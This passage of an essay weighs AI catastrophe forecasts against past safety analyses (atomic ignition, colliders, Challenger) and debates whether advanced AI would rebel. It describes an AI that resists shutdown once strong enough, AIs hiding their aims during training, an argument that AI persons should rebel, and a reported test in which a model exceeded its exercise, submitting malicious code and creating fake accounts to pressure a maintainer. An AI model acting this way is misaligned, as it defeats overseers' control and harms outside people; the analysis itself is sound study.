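It is fairer to count each group's errors on these four outcomes as one large mistake about the pace of AI, with the experts' mistake being the smaller. The outcomes weren't independent, because one unexpected burst of progress in language models would produce all four. If they had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

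Experts can misjudge AI even with much more evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carried a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, in 2026.

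The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be capturing from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. So a reader can't correct their AI forecasts by assuming that they are always too pessimistic about new technology.

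Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. These results cover three years, and they are evidence against dismissing trends just because they aren't laws.

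Accurate forecasters don't share a view of the long-run danger, which was the question the organisers most wanted to answer. The correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of catastrophe was close to zero for every danger the Institute examined, so a government that wanted to trust only the best forecasters would find both optimists and pessimists among them.

### The sceptics' record, and the pessimists'

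Pinker's record on language models is no better than the superforecasters'. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts that the models would keep getting more intelligent back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. As with the trophy puzzle, the observation was correct, but the weakness didn't last. Alexander is an opponent of Pinker's and chose which quotations to use, but failed predictions were easy to find.

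Pinker didn't attach probabilities to these guesses, so nobody can score them. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad was plainly wrong, but unlike with a vague doubt, everyone could see how wrong it was. Pinker should have given a number too, by the standard of cognitive hygiene he urged on Deutsch.

Deutsch's remark in 2023 that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon is harder to judge. It looks wrong if AGI is meant in the ordinary sense, because within three years AI had solved Navier–Stokes, which is at least a sign. But there is no agreed test for AGI in Deutsch's stricter sense. People can still dispute whether a proof of this depth must involve new explanations, so the proof doesn't settle whether he was wrong. His remark would have been more informative if he had named something that a program without creativity could never do.

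The pessimists have also made mistakes. For years many of them feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal in one jump, with no smaller disasters to warn people. The Washington blogger thinks the past year's incidents refuted that fear, because they were serious enough to alarm companies and governments but caused no mass deaths. That claim is too strong, since a jump could still come later. But forecasters should have lowered any estimate that depended on there being no warnings and raised any that depended on AI staying weak.

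Expecting faster progress justifies only a limited increase in the estimate. On the expert panel's figures, someone who used to be sure that progress would be slow and is now sure that it will be rapid should raise their probability of catastrophe by 2100 from about 2% to about 10%. That fivefold increase still leaves it far below Yampolskiy's estimate.

A forecaster's record is evidence about questions similar to those already resolved. Most of the resolved questions in the tournament concerned test scores, prices and quantities that change gradually. Predicting no change did well partly because rare events mostly didn't happen, which is no reason to trust that method about a catastrophe.

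Questions that resolve later will be more informative. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. If such events happen, people's responses will be evidence about the later steps in Carlsmith's chain, where he relied on companies and governments to learn from smaller failures.

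The surprises so far bear mainly on his first two steps, whether people can build powerful AI agents and whether they will want to. People who had forecast every test score since 2022 perfectly could therefore still disagree widely about the other four. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain and keeps his other figures gets 9.9%. With the same assumption, someone who shares Pinker's faith in engineering might cut the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 5%, and would get 1.2%. A pessimist who also treated the first two steps as certain but put each of the last four at 95% would get 81%.

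## When has understanding ruled out a catastrophe in advance?

Estimates of AI risk remain far apart because nobody has a theory from which to calculate the risk. The physicists planning the first atomic bomb in 1942 had a theory of nuclear reactions, and they used it to work out whether the bomb could end life on Earth. Their calculation is the best example Deutsch's side has of an explanation removing a fear of catastrophe.

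At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb would make the air around it enormously hot, and nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on how stars burn, did the calculation. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes Bethe in a 1991 interview as saying he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back.

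### Why the air didn't burn

Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because each carries seven positive charges, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at great speed, which requires a very high temperature. In the most dangerous version of the reaction, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release nearly two million times as much energy as one exploding molecule of TNT. This heats the surrounding nuclei, some of which may fuse in turn. But the nuclei also heat the electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

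Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret Los Alamos report of 1946, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nucleus (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Where they were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that met would fuse, that every fusion released the maximum energy, and that all of that energy stayed nearby to heat the air. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.

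The factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but it applies to conditions that a bomb was not expected to produce. Bethe (1946), who explained the argument to the public, estimated that the air around a bomb would reach only about a million degrees, because the explosion also has to heat the bomb's casing and machinery. At that temperature nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary of LA-602 in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, whereas the plutonium in the first bomb was about the size of an orange.

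Bethe also checked his conclusion against astronomy. The elements in air and water are common in stars, whose centres are about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe admitted that nobody had measured the temperature inside a star, so he counted this only as supporting evidence. He also considered a possible resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily. Even with the strongest resonance possible, the reaction fell short by many powers of ten.

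The explanation was right by a wide margin, but some of the best evidence for it arrived after the first test of an atomic bomb. That test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, a year before LA-602. Bethe insisted that the answer had been clear beforehand, but Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. LA-602 ended by recommending more work. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did not measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s, when they found that it was less often than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

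In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts give three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Neither figure comes from LA-602, which compares energies and gives no odds.

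Deutsch could fairly say that the explanation ruled out the catastrophe and that the number contributed nothing. But Oppenheimer took the danger seriously before he had an explanation. He crossed half the country to warn Compton about it when he had only a rough idea, and Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. People who believe in managing unlikely dangers would have advised both men to react this way.

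### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, physicists at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their forecast as six megatons, with a range of four to eight. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of the range. Fallout overexposed about 665 people on nearby islands to radiation, according to Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

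The usual explanation concerns the fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The designers supposedly thought that lithium-7 would do nothing, but the bomb's fast neutrons made tritium from it too. This explanation fits some of the facts. Between March and July 1954, Los Alamos physicists raised their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium more than sixfold.

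Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the lithium-7 explanation for the designers' error is also false. The two Los Alamos physicists report that lithium-7 adds little to the yield in modern computer simulations of the bomb. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged something else, perhaps how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never come out.

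So for most of seventy years, experts repeated an explanation that looked good by Deutsch's standard but was wrong. He has always accepted that good explanations can be mistaken and that people discover the mistakes through criticism, as Bates and Chadwick did. But anyone who used this explanation before then was relying on an error.

The ignition argument was safer than the yield prediction for Castle Bravo because Teller and his colleagues only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another. They could exaggerate the danger at every step and still reach that conclusion. The designers of Castle Bravo had to predict the yield of a new device to within a factor of two. Their error was large enough to poison the islanders, but an error of that size in the ignition calculation would not have changed its conclusion.

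### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use Castle Bravo in *Probing the Improbable* as an example of experts getting a calculation wrong even though they knew the stakes were high. They give the lithium-7 explanation, which was still standard. They ask what such mistakes mean for people who read safety reports.

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. This is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen with A true or with A false, but not both, so the two probabilities add up:

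P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A, then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

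One in 1,000 is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though they know a mistake can kill. Even perfect arithmetic doesn't protect against a wrong theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues attribute his mistake to radioactivity, a source of heat that nobody had yet discovered, so it is also an example of Popper's point about future knowledge.

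Deutsch would ask how anyone arrived at the other one-in-1,000 figure, the risk of disaster if the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would be two in a billion, but if it were one in ten, the overall risk would be one in 10,000. The formula is therefore a good reason not to take one in a billion at face value, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

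This reasoning might seem to forbid every action, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do it, so holding on to the pencil seems just as risky. Their reply is sensible, but it means the probabilistic approach also needs explanations, because somebody has to describe how a disaster might happen before its probability is worth considering.

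Allowing for flawed arguments hardly changes an estimate of AI risk such as Hubinger's 10%, and matters most for people who are nearly certain. Someone who is 95% sure of an argument that advanced AI can't be dangerous, and who would put the risk at 10% without it, should still put the risk at 0.5%. On the same assumptions, Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom falls to about 95%, which is still very high but makes survival hundreds of times more likely than he thinks.

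### Particle colliders

Physicists have had to write safety reports of this kind for their own machines. In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in New York, began colliding gold nuclei. One fear was that it would create a lump of *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might turn any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

The main reply was that cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can supply, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a lump of strange matter that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through without reacting, while a collider might leave one almost at rest. So physicists considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions produced, and it would end up inside new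 stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of stars that explode to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year the collider ran.

Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. The argument did have a gap, which nobody noticed until 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, just as a civilisation's is. The gap turned out to be harmless, because Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

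The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, which some feared would make black holes, was better designed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't evaporate, it would at least keep its electric charge, in which case black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago and already done their damage. If it lost its charge too, either it would need longer to swallow the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

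Each of these arguments is a backup in case the one before it is wrong, which greatly reduces the risk if the arguments are independent. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, adding a second, independent argument with the same one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw reduces the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. The arguments about black holes share some physics, so they reduce the risk by less.

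Ord and colleagues still thought that the report didn't settle the question. They calculated that, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, even a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the report would mean more than 1,000 expected deaths, unless the risk of catastrophe given a flaw was below 0.15%. They were right to ask for an argument about that last figure, but a decent one was available. Even if the report was flawed, a dangerous black hole could form only if the laws of physics allowed one, and nobody had much reason to think that they did.

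### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers can seldom show that a machine won't fail, so they estimate how often it will. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Shuttle launches. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts that after the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights killed their crews. The chance of losing at least two flights was 39% at the engineers' estimate, compared with about one in a million at the managers' figure.

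The numbers were useful here because they showed how confident the managers were. If the chance of losing a Shuttle on each launch were one in 100,000, as they estimated, NASA could have launched one every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one. A claim that the Shuttle was "very safe" would have been much harder to refute.

But nobody could use an average of one in 100 to decide whether to launch the *Challenger* on a freezing morning. The engineers could explain why the cold was dangerous. The joints in the booster rockets relied on rubber seals called O-rings, which stiffen in the cold and can let hot gas escape. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the night before the launch they argued against it for hours. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice. Thiokol's managers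 then overruled them, and seven people died. The engineers had the necessary knowledge in time, but they couldn't stop the launch.

Nuclear engineers developed *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities, much as Carlsmith did for an AI takeover. In 1975 an American government study led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 a year. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, so at that rate less than one core should have melted. At least five had: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

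The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. But Fukushima shows a general weakness of the method. A single tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three reactors. If each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of melting in any year, all three would melt in the same year about once in eight trillion years.

Rasmussen's breakdown of the risk was more useful than his estimate of the total. His team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned down the emergency cooling.

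### Asteroids

Explanation and probability have worked best together in the search for asteroids. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can use a very well tested theory of gravity to calculate its path for the next century and usually rule out a collision. They need probability for the asteroids they haven't found. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century at about one in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of asteroids this size, and none is on course to hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% are still a danger, so the chance for this century falls to about one in 120,000.

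The risk fell twentyfold without anyone deflecting an asteroid, because people learned where most of them were going. This is the kind of progress Deutsch hopes for, and a probability shows how much danger remains. The same arithmetic helps astronomers decide where to look next. They have found a much smaller share of the asteroids that could destroy a city but are too small to threaten civilisation.

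Deutsch told Walker that twenty years earlier people had ridiculed the idea of an asteroid defence, and that the present system still wouldn't stop an object arriving unusually fast or from an unexpected direction. He would like a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships to stop such objects. But his claim that nobody can give odds for objects from the Oort cloud goes too far. Astronomers see comets arrive from there every year, so they can at least say that large ones very rarely hit the Earth.

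### Which of these advantages does AI have?

Physicists could rule out atmospheric ignition because they had a tested theory, a worst case with a known limit, and an independent check from the stars. For AI, the most obvious gap is the theory. Bethe relied on George Gamow's theory of how nuclei react, which laboratory experiments had always confirmed for light nuclei, and applied it at lower energies than usual. He warned that at higher energies "new phenomena will certainly come in". AI researchers can often predict how much better a larger model will guess the next word, but they have no tested theory of what aims its training will produce. The systems that worry them most are also more capable than any they have studied, so they are extrapolating upward, the direction Bethe thought unsafe.

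A worst-case analysis is reassuring only if the worst case has a known limit. Teller and his colleagues could assume that every fusion released the maximum energy because they knew the maximum from physics. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what an AI far beyond human ability could do. Developers can sometimes establish a limit for a weak model, since a model that can't write working software can't write a computer virus, but such limits disappear as models improve.

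AI has some independent checks, because several companies train similar systems and outside organisations such as METR test them. But the testers mostly study the same kind of network in similar ways, so they could all miss the same fault. They also have no evidence comparable to the stars or the cosmic rays, where the experiment has already happened naturally countless times. The closest natural experiment is the evolution of humans, which went badly for many other species, although those species did not design humans, whereas people do design AI.

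Price adds that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas people who warn about AGI are warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet. NASA also had managers with the authority to act on a warning, though they failed to use it. In 2023, Price thought AI had no institution capable of acting on such warnings.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. By the formula, if a flawed safety argument would leave a 1% risk, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 100,000 to meet this limit. Bethe's argument about the atmosphere may well have been that reliable, but nobody has an argument about advanced AI that is nearly as reliable.

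## Would an advanced AI rebel, and what would prevent it?

Nobody has a tested theory of what aims training will produce, but there are two well-known explanations of why an advanced AI might turn on people. Deutsch worries about a rebellious AI, while most researchers who warn of catastrophe worry about a misaligned one. It matters which explanation is right, because a precaution against one kind of AI can make the other more dangerous.

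### Deutsch's slave revolt

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch follows Popper in thinking that all new knowledge comes from guessing and criticism. Even a child who copies an adult making a fire has to guess why the adult cuts a groove in the wood and gathers dry kindling, and then correct the wrong guesses. Deutsch concludes that anything that can create explanations must think in fundamentally the same way as people do, whatever its hardware, and he calls it a person.

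Deutsch sees today's AI as almost the opposite of an AGI. A chess position has far too many continuations for a program to search them all. Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to moves likely to win. An AGI could instead play the most interesting move, invent a new game, or refuse to play. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI and said that progress in one is not progress in the other.

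Deutsch argues that a mind that can have any idea can have the idea of disobeying. To rule out disobedience, its makers would have to either cripple its thinking or control it with rewards and punishments. He regards both as slavery, and says that slaves are entitled to rebel and that some eventually do.

### Aims without grievances

The misalignment account doesn't depend on the AI being a person. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends a version with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, which Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. Intelligence here means skill at achieving a goal, whatever the goal is. For example, a chess grandmaster who wanted to lose could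 do so very efficiently.

Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal. For example, an AI that wants only to prove theorems might expect to prove 1,000 of them if it keeps running. If there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts, it can expect to prove 900 by cooperating. If it tries to disable the switch and fails, it proves none. Trying is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 90%, so it will cooperate until people are too weak to stop it. It could rebel without hating anyone. A promise never to switch it off would remove this motive, but the AI would still want other people's computers so that it could prove more theorems.

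According to the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent AI could have dangerous aims, but this doesn't make such aims likely. Pinker accepts the thesis, which he traces to David Hume, and draws a comforting conclusion from it. In the conversation Walker hosted, he asked Deutsch why a powerful computer couldn't "happily be our slaves forever" if nobody had programmed it to want freedom. Pinker's conclusion would follow if makers could choose an AI's aims, but the makers of a neural network choose its training and get whatever aims the training produces.

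### Can a creative mind be obedient?

Deutsch told Pinker that he wouldn't call such a machine general, because a creative mind can't be obedient. Pinker thought it could be creative about the problem people set it, such as finding a new melody or cure, without wanting to get up and walk around. He agreed that it would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals.

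Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals. A machine looking for new sources of electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight. It would have needed values to do so, and if it couldn't revise those values, it would eventually have stopped making progress.

A creative AI must be able to change its plans, but his example doesn't show that it must be able to give up the aim those plans serve. Steam and sunlight are both means of generating electricity, and an engineer can switch from one to the other and still want electricity. Forced labour also doesn't always prevent creative work. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, while he was a prisoner of the secret police.

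Deutsch could answer that the police controlled what Tupolev did but not what he thought, so they could never be sure of him. That reply is fair, but it supports only the narrower claim that nobody can guarantee the obedience of a mind that can have any idea. This claim is probably true. Deutsch himself writes that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. People who fear misaligned AI would agree and find this alarming.

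The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made an argument close to Deutsch's. They wrote that a superintelligent AI could reason about ethics, so it would see that turning everyone into paperclips is wrong and adopt a better goal. Häggström replies that the AI would need some standard for comparing goals, and the standard it already has is the number of paperclips. Switching to preserving ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It could understand the claim that killing everyone is bad and still reject it, just as an intelligent person understands and rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström allows for special cases. The paperclip maximiser would agree to change its goal if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight but offered to maintain a mountain of them in return for the change.

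The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. This makes his argument true by definition, so no counterexample can refute it, but we also can't use it to predict whether any real AI will have such a rigid goal. Humans mostly don't, which Häggström attributes to confusion about what they want. He suggests that a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose is among the closest human equivalents to his AI. A neural network has no line of code that specifies its goal, and its goals may turn out to be as muddled as those of humans.

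Deutsch may well be right that an advanced AI would revise its values, but the same ability would let it give up kindness as well as a goal like making paperclips. He expects the revisions to be improvements because of what Popper called traditions of criticism, the habits that let people in an open society challenge each other's ideas without destroying the society. These traditions work partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else for long, and an AI far beyond human ability might be able to.

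He also argues that fanatical minds are less dangerous than they seem, because restricting someone's creativity to a single purpose makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is prehistory, when societies suppressed new ideas and hardly progressed for hundreds of thousands of years. But those societies taught their members to fear anything new, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would welcome any new idea that helped it make more of them.

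The OpenAI model that solved Navier–Stokes poses a dilemma for Deutsch, because it did very difficult work on a problem that people had chosen. If the work was creative, then creativity is compatible with doing what one is asked. If it wasn't, then an AI can be extremely capable without being creative, and his argument that a creative mind must be free doesn't apply to such an AI.

### Servants who want to serve

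Even if Pinker is right that people can build capable minds with no wish for freedom, doing so may be wrong. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that because a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, it is permissible for engineers to design an AI that would gladly make the same choice.

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) considers the case most favourable to the engineers. The AI is about as sophisticated as a human, enjoys its work, never has to do anything immoral and is free to leave. It has wanted to serve since it came into existence, so nobody has erased any earlier wishes. Bales argues that creating it would still impair its autonomy, because all its desires derive from someone else's. For example, it vacuums because a person wants a clean room. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and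 invites the guests he wants to see, although she has some wishes of her own and the AI has none.

One objection is that people breed labradors to enjoy fetching, and few think that wrong. Bales replies that labradors want plenty of other things, and often want to fetch more than their owners want them to. Another objection is that the servant can't complain, since it wouldn't otherwise have existed. Bales answers that a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly, even if the child would rather be a slave than never have lived.

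In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that no AI with the moral standing of a human should be safe. He defines a safe AI as one that can be relied on not to act against human interests. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a girl's life slightly better. Schwitzgebel thinks a person should have enough self-respect to question the values of those who made them and to rebel against severe oppression, violently if necessary.

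Schwitzgebel accepts that a misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction. He still advises anyone who wants a safe AI to build one that isn't a person, and to avoid building safe AIs whose status is in doubt, though he would allow an exception if building one safe AI person were the only way to save humanity. This advice will be hard to follow, because he also thinks that even a century is an optimistic estimate for working out which systems deserve rights. Deutsch expects any AGI to have feelings, since in his view the brain does nothing but compute, while Pinker doubts that anyone will ever be able to tell whether an AI has them.

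If Bales and Schwitzgebel are right, Klara's makers wronged her even though she will never rebel. The ethical case against willing servants is then a reason not to build them, but it isn't evidence that they would revolt. Some people don't accept the ethical case at all, and Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI servants. Deutsch's account rules out a mind like Klara's, because he thinks a mind that couldn't want freedom couldn't be creative either.

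### Would a morally better AI be safer?

Deutsch hopes that AGIs brought up in a decent society will be decent. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that an AI can be safe without being moral, and vice versa. A dishonest, abusive chatbot is quite safe if it can talk only to a few researchers. An AI that cares only about the greatest total good might kill human test subjects to develop a treatment that would save more people.

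Farming is a less exotic example. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. An AI that took their suffering as seriously as some philosophers do might decide that people shouldn't run the farms or the governments that permit them. It might be right about the animals, but if it took power and never gave it back, the result would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

When morality and safety conflict and the possible harm is extreme, D'Alessandro would put safety first, because people can relax a precaution later but can't undo extinction. They also couldn't be sure that an AI had the right moral principles or was applying them correctly, and there may be no true principles for it to have. Finally, he cites Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought people would be right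 to resist anyway, out of something like loyalty to their own kind.

The point about extinction is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on any theory of ethics. But if the AI is a person, acting on this point would mean confining somebody who has done nothing wrong.

### Upbringing or training

Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child. He would give AGIs full human rights, and he told Pinker that people would need to change their laws, including education laws, so that AGIs could join society. He believes this is the only known way to keep such a mind from becoming immoral. Developers who worry about misalignment instead train a model to behave as they want, then test it in situations that might lead it to misbehave. Deutsch expects that any testing while creating an AGI could be counterproductive, as he thinks it is in educating humans. He would also abandon setting a measurable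 objective and training a program to meet it, which is how companies make today's models.

| What people do | If the AI is rebellious | If the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Give it rights and property | It loses its main grievance | It gains resources for its own aims |
| Control it more tightly | It has more reason to resist | It can do less harm |
| Reward good behaviour in training | It may learn to hide its resentment | Its aims may improve, or it may learn to hide them |

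To support his remedy, Deutsch told Pinker that very few children, perhaps one in 100 million at most, become adults who seriously threaten the society around them. He thinks people can do better with AGIs, partly because those who make the first one will have a stake in society and will know they are doing something new.

Many more children than that grow up to commit murder, so he must mean people who endanger civilisation. At his rate there would be about 80 of them among the eight billion people alive. But these people must have both the wish and the ability to do great harm. In his thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons, Bostrom assumes that a few people in every million would want to destroy a city, which is a few hundred in every 100 million. If both figures are about right, nearly all the people who wish to do great harm are harmless only because they lack the means, which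 a highly capable AGI would have.

Copying also changes the risk. If people raised a billion AGIs separately and each had a one-in-100-million chance of becoming dangerous, about ten would, and the rest could help to stop them. If people instead raised one AGI and copied it a billion times, there would almost certainly be no dangerous ones, but in the unlucky case all billion would be dangerous. Copying would be the better choice if Deutsch's figure applied to the original, but there is no track record for estimating the chance for the first mind of a new kind. If it were one in 100, copying would create a one-in-100 chance of a billion dangerous AGIs. The copies would grow apart as they had different experiences, but they would all start with whatever had gone wrong in the original's upbringing.

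The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody could punish an AGI, because it could restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share, so courts could fine an AGI and leave it with less to run on. He adds that the law already has ways to deal with gang bosses who send others to commit their crimes. This is a good answer unless the AGI can defeat the police.

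He also dismisses the fear that AGIs will outpace people by running on faster hardware, arguing that the same technology will speed up human thought. Perhaps it will, but AGIs could use the hardware at once, while people would first have to work out how to connect it to a brain. An AGI that thought 100 times as fast as a human would get through an eighteen-year childhood in about 66 days, which would leave its parents little time to notice that something was going wrong.

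The frequency is also based entirely on human children, who are born with a capacity for affection and a need for company that their parents can build on. A wolf cub raised by a loving family still has a wolf's instincts. Deutsch would say that people, unlike wolves, can reconsider their instincts. That is a reason to think an AGI *could* adopt humane values, but not that it would.

Even among humans, the rate depends on the society. Far more than one in 100 million of the children who grew up in Germany between the wars went on to serve a regime that threatened civilisation. This supports Deutsch's belief that culture matters a lot, but it also shows that his figure holds only for certain societies in certain periods. By his own standard, he would need to derive the figure from a good explanation, and he can't derive a figure for minds that people can copy, speed up and build without human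 instincts from his explanation of why children turn out well.

### A hacking test and some bad work

In 2026 two AI models misbehaved in ways that bear on this disagreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

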